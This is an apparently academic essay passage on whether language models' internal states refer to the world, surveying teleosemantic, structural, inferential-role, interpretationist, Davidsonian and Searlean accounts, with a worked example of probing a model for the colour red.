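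Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* (2026) applies a theory like Millikan's to one algorithm that produces word embeddings, and also concludes that their content is linguistic. On this analysis, an embedding describes the contexts in which a word appears. It is what Millikan calls a "pushmi-pullyu" representation, one that describes and directs at the same time, like a honeybee's dance, which indicates where the nectar is and sends other bees there. Presumably the embedding of "red" describes that word's contexts and directs the program's predictions based on them. Changing one embedding into another corresponds to a change in the contexts described.

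This is convincing for a simple program. If its numbers for "red" record how often the word occurs near "fire", they are right or wrong about English. Even if fires were green, the numbers would not be wrong as long as people kept writing the same things.

For larger models, Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a state can perform a further function by predicting words, much as a heart pumps blood by contracting. People can express any one fact in a vast number of ways, and a model needs far fewer parameters to track the fact and work out the wording than to memorise the sentences. Training should therefore favour states that track facts, at least where text depends closely on those facts.

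Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to predict moves from written records of Othello games. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. Researchers still found directions in its internal numbers that corresponded to whether each square was empty, held by the player about to move, or held by the opponent. When they changed a square inside the model from the opponent's to the current player's, its predictions changed to fit the altered board.

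This is strong evidence that predicting text can lead a model to track something it never receives as input, but weaker evidence that the model's states can be about the world beyond text. A program generated most of the games in the original study as random sequences of legal moves, so there were no physical boards for the states to be about. The list of moves also completely determines the position, so Butlin could say that the states only summarise the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that games are unusually tidy, and claim only that prediction can produce reference in limited domains.

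They also suggest that a prompt can create functions temporarily. Patel and Pavlick's prompts paired colour words with numerical codes. The right continuation depended on the actual colours, and the model may in effect have searched for internal states that fit the examples. But this selection would have to happen while the model processes a single prompt, which stretches the idea of a selection history a good deal.

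### A captioning model's dogs

If the argument from tuning works, it applies to text-only models, so images are not necessary for reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images are not sufficient either. They imagine a model that has learned to predict what comes next in recordings of everything people sense and do over a lifetime. It would have as much sensorimotor grounding as anyone could require, but its training would still reward it only for predicting recordings.

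For the same reason, they doubt that CLIP's states refer to the world. Those states carry information about dogs because people photographed real dogs and wrote the captions, but training rewarded CLIP only for matching each picture with its own caption.

A model that writes captions might be trained on a photograph of a fox at dusk that somebody captioned "Our neighbour's dog". If training rewards the model for predicting that caption, its dog state meets the training standard by responding to the fox. A real example is the model trained on one child's video, which connected "hand" with sand. A trainer who looked at the photograph and penalised "dog" would introduce a standard by which the dog state was wrong.

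The function of a state in an ordinary captioning model depends on why the state helped over the whole course of training. The state used to caption dogs mostly helped because there was a dog in front of the camera, which caused both the picture and the caption, so its function need not concern only captions. One mislabelled fox doesn't settle what the state is for, any more than one frog that snaps at a shadow and happens to catch a fly settles what the frog's state is for. Coelho Mollo and Millière reason similarly about text, where they expect training to favour states that track the causes behind the data. If the reasoning works for text, it is hard to see why it should always fail for captioned photographs.

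Their best answer is probably that matching images to captions is too easy. CLIP could usually find the right caption without identifying who was eating what, and a captioning model might likewise rely on collars, leads and lawns to describe pictures of dogs. Researchers would then have to investigate whether a particular model has a state that tracks dogs, because they can't infer it from the training objective.

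Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a captioning model built on an already trained language model inherits whatever reference the language model had, and that a superficial link to pictures adds only sensorimotor grounding. Oddly, the captioning model's state for dogs could then be about dogs because of the training on text, and not at all because of the photographs.

Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar argument about bodies. In SayCan, a robot system from 2022, a language model breaks instructions into steps and separate software carries them out. If the robot drops a cup, the language model learns nothing from it, so the body adds nothing to what the model's states are about. Newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, learn from images, language and movement together. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some of these systems' states persist through training because they help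 the robot to act successfully, which would give those states functions that concern the world. This depends on how the robot learns. A robot that learns by copying recorded demonstrations is trained to match the recording, so it raises the same question as the captioning model.

### Does the contact have to be direct?

Harnad rejects this solution. He insists that a learner's words must ultimately depend on words that the *same* learner has connected directly with things by sensing and acting. The people who wrote about fire grounded the word in their own experience, but on his view that does not ground it for the model.

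Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a link with the senses does not itself explain reference, and that a history of causes and selection could establish reference without the senses. Harnad is right that a chain of borrowed reference must start with someone who didn't borrow it. The main question is whether each learner must also have some reference that isn't borrowed. The example of uranium doesn't settle this, because someone who has never seen uranium has still seen metal and felt weight, whereas a text-only model has to borrow everything.

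Cojocariu turns this difference into an objection to teleosemantics for language models. A frog whose signal goes wrong too often will starve, so the animal that has the signal also suffers from its errors. With a language model, the raters deal with the world, and the model gets only a number from them, which makes similar text more or less likely. He adds that a fly controls the frog's signal from moment to moment, whereas fires only help to explain how a model's parameters got their values.

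Parts of this objection would rule out too much. A sniffer dog has no interest in bombs and learns to signal explosives because its handler rewards it, yet we still count a signal at a harmless suitcase as a mistake. Moment-to-moment control can't be necessary for thought either, since palaeontologists think about dinosaurs, which have no such control over their thoughts. Cojocariu could answer that the dog smells the explosives and the palaeontologist has handled bones. That is fair, but the objection then rests on Harnad's demand for direct contact, and it no longer matters whose interests drive the selection. Training doesn't always involve raters either, since companies also reward models automatically, for instance when code that a model has written passes its tests.

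Cojocariu imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. Their use of "outside" soon changes, because going outside unprotected would kill them, but the model still recommends stepping out for fresh air. He concludes that the model's states follow text about a world rather than the world itself.

Teleosemantics predicts this sort of lag, though. If you move a frog to a place where people flick lead pellets past it, it will keep snapping at them. On Millikan's theory, these snaps are mistakes because the frog's signal got its function in the old pond. The model's advice might be mistaken for the same reason. A critic can still say that the model's output counts as advice only because the settlers read it that way, so the case doesn't favour either side.

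### Functions without a history

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact copy of him. This "Swampman" goes home and greets Davidson's friends. But neither evolution nor learning has selected any of Swampman's states for anything, so a purely historical version of teleosemantics has the strange consequence that none of those states is about Davidson's friends or anything else.

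Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the equivalent for models. Suppose a network's parameters are set at random and happen to match those of a fully trained chatbot. The two would write the same things, but they argue that the untrained network's states would have no content, because nothing in its history makes some of its outputs successes and others failures. A little tuning would begin to supply such a history. If a network instead happened to reach the same parameters through training on text prediction alone, its states would have whatever content prediction can confer, but not the content that the chatbot's states owe to tuning.

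An engineer who wants to know why a chatbot gives bad medical advice may not care how its states arose. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, therefore proposes to define a model's function by its present purpose instead of its history. If people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, that is its function, whatever its training rewarded. Each part's function is then whatever it does that helps the chatbot answer them.

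Under this proposal, a part can have a function even if nobody knows what it does. Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know this, but according to the abstract, forming the plates was still the minerals' function because it served the builders' purpose. The proposal also allows for error, since a state that should carry information about capital cities but doesn't has malfunctioned. The randomly created chatbot's states would have content as soon as somebody put the chatbot to use.

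Butlin would presumably object that putting a finished model to work gives it only the doorstop sort of function. Another worry is that content would again depend on people, which Harnad wanted to avoid. A state's content would not depend on how anyone interprets that state, just as the plates' function did not depend on what the Romans thought of them, but it could change while the model stayed the same. Suppose one company uses a model to answer medical questions, and another uses an identical copy to write lines for a quack doctor in a comedy. A state that leads to false claims about rashes would be malfunctioning at the first company and working properly at the second.

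### A test for RED

In 2023 Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for saying that part of a language model represents a property. For a state in a text-only model to represent red, for example, the state must carry information about red, the model must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent red.

They could look for the information with a probe, a small program that learns to read a property from a model's internal numbers. They give the model thousands of short descriptions, half of them of red things, and record its internal numbers $h$ for each. They then look for weights $w$, scaled so that their squares add up to 1, that make the score

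$$r = w \cdot h$$

positive for red things and negative for others, and they check the probe on new descriptions. Real models have thousands of such numbers, but suppose there are only two. If a ripe tomato gives $h = (2, 1)$ and the weights are $(0.6, 0.8)$, the score is $1.2 + 0.8 = 2$, and the probe classifies the tomato as red.

The probe might have learned to detect the word "red" rather than the colour. The new descriptions should therefore include a jacket "the colour of a stop sign", which is red although the word is missing, and a red-brick house painted white.

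A model can also carry information without using it. Vo and colleagues could use a probe to read the number of a chicken's legs from image encoders, but vision-language models still gave the usual number. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers can remove it by subtracting $r$ times $w$ from $h$. This leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, which has a score of zero. If the model uses the state, it should now do worse on questions that depend on colour, such as whether the tomato is ready to pick, but not on questions about the tomato's weight. The researchers should also make an equally large change in a random direction to check whether any damage would have had the same effect.

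Researchers can test for misrepresentation by putting in the wrong value. Subtracting $2rw$ gives $(-0.4, -2.2)$, which has a score of −2, as if the tomato were not red. If the model then advises waiting another week, although the description says that the tomato is bright red, the altered state has caused an error much as a false belief would. Researchers did something similar when they changed squares inside Othello-GPT. Mistakes that arise without interference would be better evidence. For example, the score might stay positive for a tomato that a story described as green two pages earlier, and the model might recommend picking it.

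A state that tracks how people write about colours could pass all these tests, so teleosemantics also requires comparing models with different training, using cases where the facts differ from what people usually write. On Mars the sky around the setting sun looks blue, but most writing about sunsets, and about Mars, mentions red. Suppose the state is positive for Martian sunsets in a plain language model, then turns negative after the model is tuned for accuracy. Suppose it also changes in the right direction for similar cases the raters never saw, and tuning the same model only for politeness has no such effect. That would be good evidence that tuning for accuracy had selected the state for carrying information about colour. Anyone who thinks a state's content depends on its present purpose rather than its history could skip this comparison and ask only whether the state helps the model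 with its current job.

The state might still not represent exactly what we mean by "red". Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that models have partly "alien" contents, because training rewards different things from those that matter in human life. A state's function might be to track some mixture of ripe tomatoes, stop signs and danger, a mixture people have no word for. Researchers could look for this by testing how the state responds to borderline cases, such as rust, pink paint and a warning sign printed in green.

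## Accounts of content based on structure, inference or interpretation

Some accounts of content start from how a system's states are arranged, the inferences that connect them, or the behaviour of the whole system, rather than from what a state was selected to do. These accounts appeal to anyone who thinks a text-only model might have concepts, because such a model has structure, draws inferences and behaves in complicated ways even though it has never seen an apple.

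### Maps that a system uses

A railway map shows the order of the stations by the order of its dots. If the printer swaps two dots, the map is wrong. On a structural account, some internal states represent the world in much the same way. There is a way to pair each state $a$ with an outside thing $f(a)$ so that a relation $R$ among the states matches a relation $S$ among the things:

$$R(a,b)\ \text{ holds exactly when }\ S(f(a),f(b))\ \text{ holds}$$

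The two relations can be of different kinds. Rats have "place cells", each most active when the rat is in a particular place. As Iwan Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, cells for neighbouring places tend to excite each other strongly, so the strength of a connection corresponds to nearness. In several models of how mammals plan routes, the brain uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal before the animal moves. The best argument for the structural account is that it explains such successes. The rat reaches its goal because its map is accurate, and it would get lost if the map were wrong.

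Matching structures are easy to find, which is a problem for accounts that base content on structure. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that any collection with enough members has some set of relations that fits a given structure. Even when the relations are fixed, a structure can fit the wrong things, as when a person's similarity judgments still matched after apple and hammer changed places. In Williams's example, the distances between points in a frog's pattern of brain activity might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but nobody would conclude from this that the frog is thinking about asteroids.

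Williams therefore requires the system to use the correspondence, which involves two conditions. First, the relations among the states must affect what the system does next. Neurons might differ slightly in colour, for example, but nothing in the brain responds to those differences, so they can't represent anything. Second, the system's success must depend on how well its states match the things they supposedly represent. The frog fails the second condition because a better match with the asteroids would not help it catch flies.

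Williams finds some evidence that language models meet the first part. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) gave models a question about the capital of France, with its answer, followed by a question about the capital of Poland. At certain layers, the models added a list of numbers to their state, which changed the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same list to the models' states for other countries, "China" tended to become "Beijing" and "Somalia" "Mogadishu". Adding the list had no effect in 37% of cases, so it is only part of how the models find capitals. But the result suggests that a relation between states, and not just each state by itself, can affect the output.

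The second part is harder to establish, because text has a structure too. "Warsaw" is related to "Poland" in what people write, much as the city is related to the country. Williams suggests adjusting a model's states to match either the real capitals or the most common word pairings, and seeing which adjustment helps more. The real capital and the most common pairing probably differ for Nigeria, whose largest city, Lagos, is not its capital.

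Researchers would also have to decide what counts as helping. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but would correctly predict what people are likely to write. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, Williams judges success by the model's training, so "Warsaw" would be a success for a model trained only to predict text but a failure for one that people also rewarded for accuracy.

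An experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023) shows how much difference this makes. They found directions in two models' internal numbers that corresponded to latitude and longitude. Pushing a city's numbers away from its true position made the models much worse at naming its country, while pushing them closer helped a little, as if the models were using a map. However, both models had learned only to predict text, so by Williams's standard the researchers should have measured whether the answers became less probable, not less accurate. They also didn't check whether disturbing a pattern among words would have harmed performance as much.

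Williams concludes that text-only models could represent the world in this way, but nobody has yet shown that they do. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), however, argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models already meet the structural condition, because their states for colours and directions are arranged like the colours and directions themselves. This shows that the structures match, but Williams would also ask for evidence that the models' success depends on the match.

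His solution also makes the structural account less of an alternative to teleosemantics than it first appears, since a model's training history determines what counts as success. It is easier to see how a vision-language model's success could depend on real things, especially if the model controls a robot. But the model would still have to use the right structure. If its internal states reflected the position of a mug under a table, but its answers depended only on which words usually go together, those states would not represent where the mug is.

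### What follows from being a postage stamp

You have probably never considered a postage stamp made of glass, or one larger than a house, but you would still count either as a stamp if people bought it and attached it to a parcel to pay for delivery. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use these cases to argue that reference can't determine the concept of a stamp, since nobody has thought of everything it might refer to. They think the concept's content comes mainly from its role, meaning its relations to other concepts such as LETTER, PAYMENT and DELIVERY. On this view, the relation to PAYMENT explains why people could tell straight away, when credit cards became a new form of payment, that they might buy stamps with them.

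The same account handles concepts that refer to nothing, such as PERPETUAL MOTION MACHINE, and explains how two concepts of one thing can differ. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people who didn't know this drew different conclusions from each.

Piantadosi and Hill believe that a model can learn such roles from text because human concepts helped to produce the text. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also cite a mathematical result that a system that varies in many dimensions can sometimes be reconstructed from a record of just one of them. This shows that a limited record can contain a surprising amount of information, though not that text contains enough. They think researchers can't settle what a model means from its training data or design alone, and have to examine how its internal states relate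 to each other.

The main objection is that a concept's role doesn't determine what the concept refers to, even in logic. Piantadosi and Hill say that a symbol means AND only if it combines with the symbols for TRUE and FALSE in the right way. Suppose a system has two symbols, A and B, and an operation that gives A when both inputs are A, and B otherwise. If A stands for true, the operation is AND. If A stands for false, it is OR, because it gives false only when both inputs are false. The pattern is the same in both cases, so something else has to distinguish them, such as whether the system goes on to assert the sentences it marks with A.

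For APPLE, the missing element presumably has to involve apples. Piantadosi and Hill say that you can work out what a concept refers to if you have the right relations between concepts. This is true of stamps if you already know what letters and payments are, but if every concept gets its reference from others, we have the problem of Harnad's Chinese dictionary, which defines symbols only by other symbols. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role, which matters for some concepts and not others. That seems right for JUSTICE, but it means accepting that a text-only model may lack an important part of the role of COCONUT.

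It is also unclear how much of a concept's role two thinkers must share to have the same concept. If every inference counts, people who disagree about whether penguins are graceful have different concepts of penguins. Piantadosi and Hill prefer to treat meaning as a matter of degree. People's concept of water had some meaning before they discovered its chemical composition, and the discovery made it richer. In Piantadosi and Hill's view, a text-only model's concepts likewise already have meaning, and images would enrich them, with no point at which meaning suddenly appears. On this account, a vision-language model could have a fuller concept of apples than a text-only one, provided that training on pictures changed the inferences it makes.

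Researchers have long disagreed about whether a model trained only on text can understand language. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers who answered a 2022 survey agreed that it could, in some non-trivial sense.

### Thought without senses

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues that a thinker might not need senses. He imagines a "pure thinker" that has never been able to sense anything, including its own body, and has no mental images. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described a similar case, a floating man who comes into existence in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, and is still aware that he exists. Chalmers begins with a pure thinker that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, and eventually proves that there are infinitely many primes.

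Chalmers sees no contradiction in this, and takes it to be possible unless someone can explain why it isn't. Barsalou's theory that all concepts consist of pieces of perception would be one explanation, but Chalmers thinks that the evidence supports the theory for only some human concepts, and would in any case show little about other kinds of mind. Externalism would be another. Perhaps nobody can think about water without some connection to water, but it doesn't follow that nobody can think about the number two without a connection to their surroundings.

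An opponent can reply that the case only *seems* possible, because we picture something thinking about the number two without saying what makes its thoughts about two instead of something else with the same role. This is less of a problem for numbers than for apples, because arguably all that matters about a number is its place in the structure. Chalmers accepts a limit of this kind, since he thinks a pure thinker could wonder whether anything causes its thoughts but could not fully grasp RED or PAINFUL and probably couldn't think about Barack Obama.

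Chalmers thinks that a pure thinker could borrow the reference of "Obama" from other people if it could also exchange messages with them. Two identical thinkers with this ability, one on Earth and one on Putnam's Twin Earth, would each use "water" to refer to the liquid on its own planet. Their grasp of RED would still be incomplete, like Mary's before she leaves her room.

Chalmers argues only that a lack of senses doesn't rule out thought in language models. He doesn't claim that they think, since they might fail to for other reasons, such as a lack of consciousness. His argument succeeds against anyone who holds that all thought requires senses. It is weaker against Harnad, who could allow that a mind without senses might think only about arithmetic and still insist that a mind needs senses to think about horses.

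Chalmers also doubts that a camera makes as much difference to a model as sight makes to a person. Seeing and reading are very different processes in the human brain, but a vision-language model receives both pictures and text as strings of binary numbers. If a text-only model received the same numbers written out and handled them equally well, it would be strange for only the vision-language model to have sensory concepts. He leaves the question open but leans towards saying that the text-only model would, in a way, be sensing too.

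### Reading beliefs off behaviour

In 1974 David Lewis asked how we could work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means if we knew every physical fact about him but nothing about his mind. Interpretationists think that having a belief is nothing more than being a creature whose best interpretation includes it, so they don't need to find a particular state in Karl's head and trace its links to the world.

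Daniel Dennett held that something really has beliefs if you can predict its behaviour reliably and in detail by taking the "intentional stance", which means treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, you could try to predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits or its program, but it is much easier to assume that it wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a good move. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is, by contrast, predicts nothing that you didn't already expect.

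The best argument for this view is that it matches how we decide what people think, which we do without examining their brains. The usual objection is that it credits too many things with minds. In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible stage of every conversation of a certain length. It would talk like a person but would only be looking things up. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that the view goes wrong in the same way with artificial systems. An interpretationist could answer by letting a system's inner workings count, as Lewis did. Wu (2026) points out in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that even if content depends on interpretation, we still need to know what makes a physical system eligible for it.

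For language models, the question is whether their behaviour is coherent enough for an interpreter to credit them with beliefs. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as someone with that belief would. But when completing "Rome has a tower called", it didn't mention the Eiffel Tower. An interpreter who had seen only the travel advice would credit the model with a belief that its other answers don't support.

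Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models act consistently enough for goals to be the best explanation of what they write. They find models' behaviour in games to be suggestive but not decisive evidence of goals. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes that the systems we talk to have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, whether or not it has real beliefs. This is a useful way to describe chatbots, but it leaves open whether their states have the same sort of content as ours.

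### Two speakers and one apple

Donald Davidson's account of interpretation gives the outside world a much larger role. Like Quine's linguist with "gavagai", his interpreter works out an unknown language by noting when a speaker accepts each sentence. She has to assume that he is mostly right, because otherwise any sentence could mean anything.

Davidson later argued that thought requires at least two creatures who respond to a shared object. If a child says "apple" whenever an apple is in front of her, the apple causes her response, but so do the light that reaches her eye and the tree the apple grew on. Nothing about the child alone shows which of these she is responding to. If her father also responds to the apple, and each notices the other's response, we can trace a line of causes back from each of them. The lines meet at the apple, and Davidson took that to be what her word is about.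 He called this triangulation. He also thought that it gives the child the idea of being wrong, since her father may say "pear" when she says "apple".

Verheggen (2018), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, takes triangulation to support Davidson's claims that thought is essentially public and that a thinker needs a concept of objectivity. Kirk Ludwig has questioned whether the argument shows that thought must be social, and Verheggen (2020) defends it in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*. Someone living alone would surely learn something about being wrong from repeated mistakes, such as tripping over the same rock twice.

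Davidson's view of meaning counts against text-only models. He argued in 1990 that typed conversation can't show that a computer means anything, because the questioner can't observe how its words are connected with things. When a person and a text-only model exchange messages about apples, the text is the only thing they both respond to.

A photograph of an apple is of limited help, because the lines from the person and the model meet first at the picture, with the apple further back. If the person holds an apple up to the model's live camera, the lines meet at the apple. Vision-language models could therefore meet Davidson's requirement in some uses and not in others. A model would also have to treat the other speaker's response as a reason to think that either it or the speaker is mistaken, and a camera cannot give it that ability.

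### The man in the room

John Searle thought that neither human-like behaviour nor a camera would be enough for a computer to understand language. In his 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in a story in Chinese, for example about a customer who is served a burnt hamburger and storms out, and ask in Chinese whether the customer ate it. The man matches the shapes of the characters against his rules to choose which characters to pass back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea that they are about a hamburger. Since he does everything a computer running the same program would do, Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

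The robot reply holds that the Chinese room lacks any contact with the world. A computer inside a robot, with a camera to see and limbs to move about, could connect the word for "hamburger" with hamburgers. This is very close to the idea that sensorimotor grounding supplies what text leaves out.

Searle answered that anyone who makes this reply gives up the claim he was attacking, because they admit that thought involves more than manipulating symbols. He also thought that adding a camera and arms wouldn't produce understanding. He imagined the man and his rulebook inside the robot, where some of the characters the man receives come from the camera and some of those he sends out move the robot's arms. The man doesn't know this, and to him they are just more shapes. The robot might pick up a hamburger, but the man would understand no more than before. Searle would presumably say the same of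 a vision-language model, which receives a photograph as more numbers.

Philosophers distinguish between original and derived intentionality. The word "apples" on a shopping list is about apples only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. Your thought that you need apples has original intentionality because it is about apples without anyone having to interpret it. Searle, who called original intentionality "intrinsic", held that a computer's symbols have meaning only for the people who program and use it. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* gives a more favourable account of derived meaning, in which the names a chatbot uses have "derivative" reference that comes from its designers' intentions.

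If Searle was right, no amount of grounding would give a program concepts of its own. Even if engineers added touch, taste and years of conversation, until the system sorted apples and pears exactly as we do, its states would be about apples only because we interpret them that way. Searle accepted that a machine could think, since he regarded the brain as a machine that does, but he thought it would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's. He never explained what those powers are, so no test of what a system says or does could show that it had them.

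Many critics reply that Searle should have considered whether the whole system understands Chinese, not just the man. The man is only one part of the system, and we don't expect a single neuron to understand Chinese either. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and leave the room, so that he was the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this assumes that the man would be aware of any understanding his rule-following produced, which is part of what the critics deny.

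Jerry Fodor objected that Searle had tested only one odd kind of connection with the world, which runs through a man who shuffles papers. Its failure doesn't show that every other connection would fail. Harnad similarly argued that a robot's sensors do something other than manipulate symbols. The man can follow rules for symbols that come from a camera, but he can't do the camera's work of turning light into signals without responding to light. This argument applies more strongly to a robot whose sensors are part of how it thinks than to a vision-language model, which usually receives a picture that a separate camera has already turned into numbers.

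Dennett rejected the distinction between original and derived intentionality. He imagined someone who wants to be frozen for 400 years and builds a robot to protect their body and find power for it. The robot will have to recognise dangers and make plans that its builder never thought of, but on Searle's view its goals are only derived from the builder's. Dennett pointed out that, in much the same sense, natural selection built us to protect our genes. If the robot's intentionality is derived, so is ours, and derived intentionality must be good enough for real thought. Searle could answer that natural selection has no purposes from which ours could derive. In that case our thoughts got their content from a process that understood nothing, and it is hard to see why training could not give a machine content in the same way.
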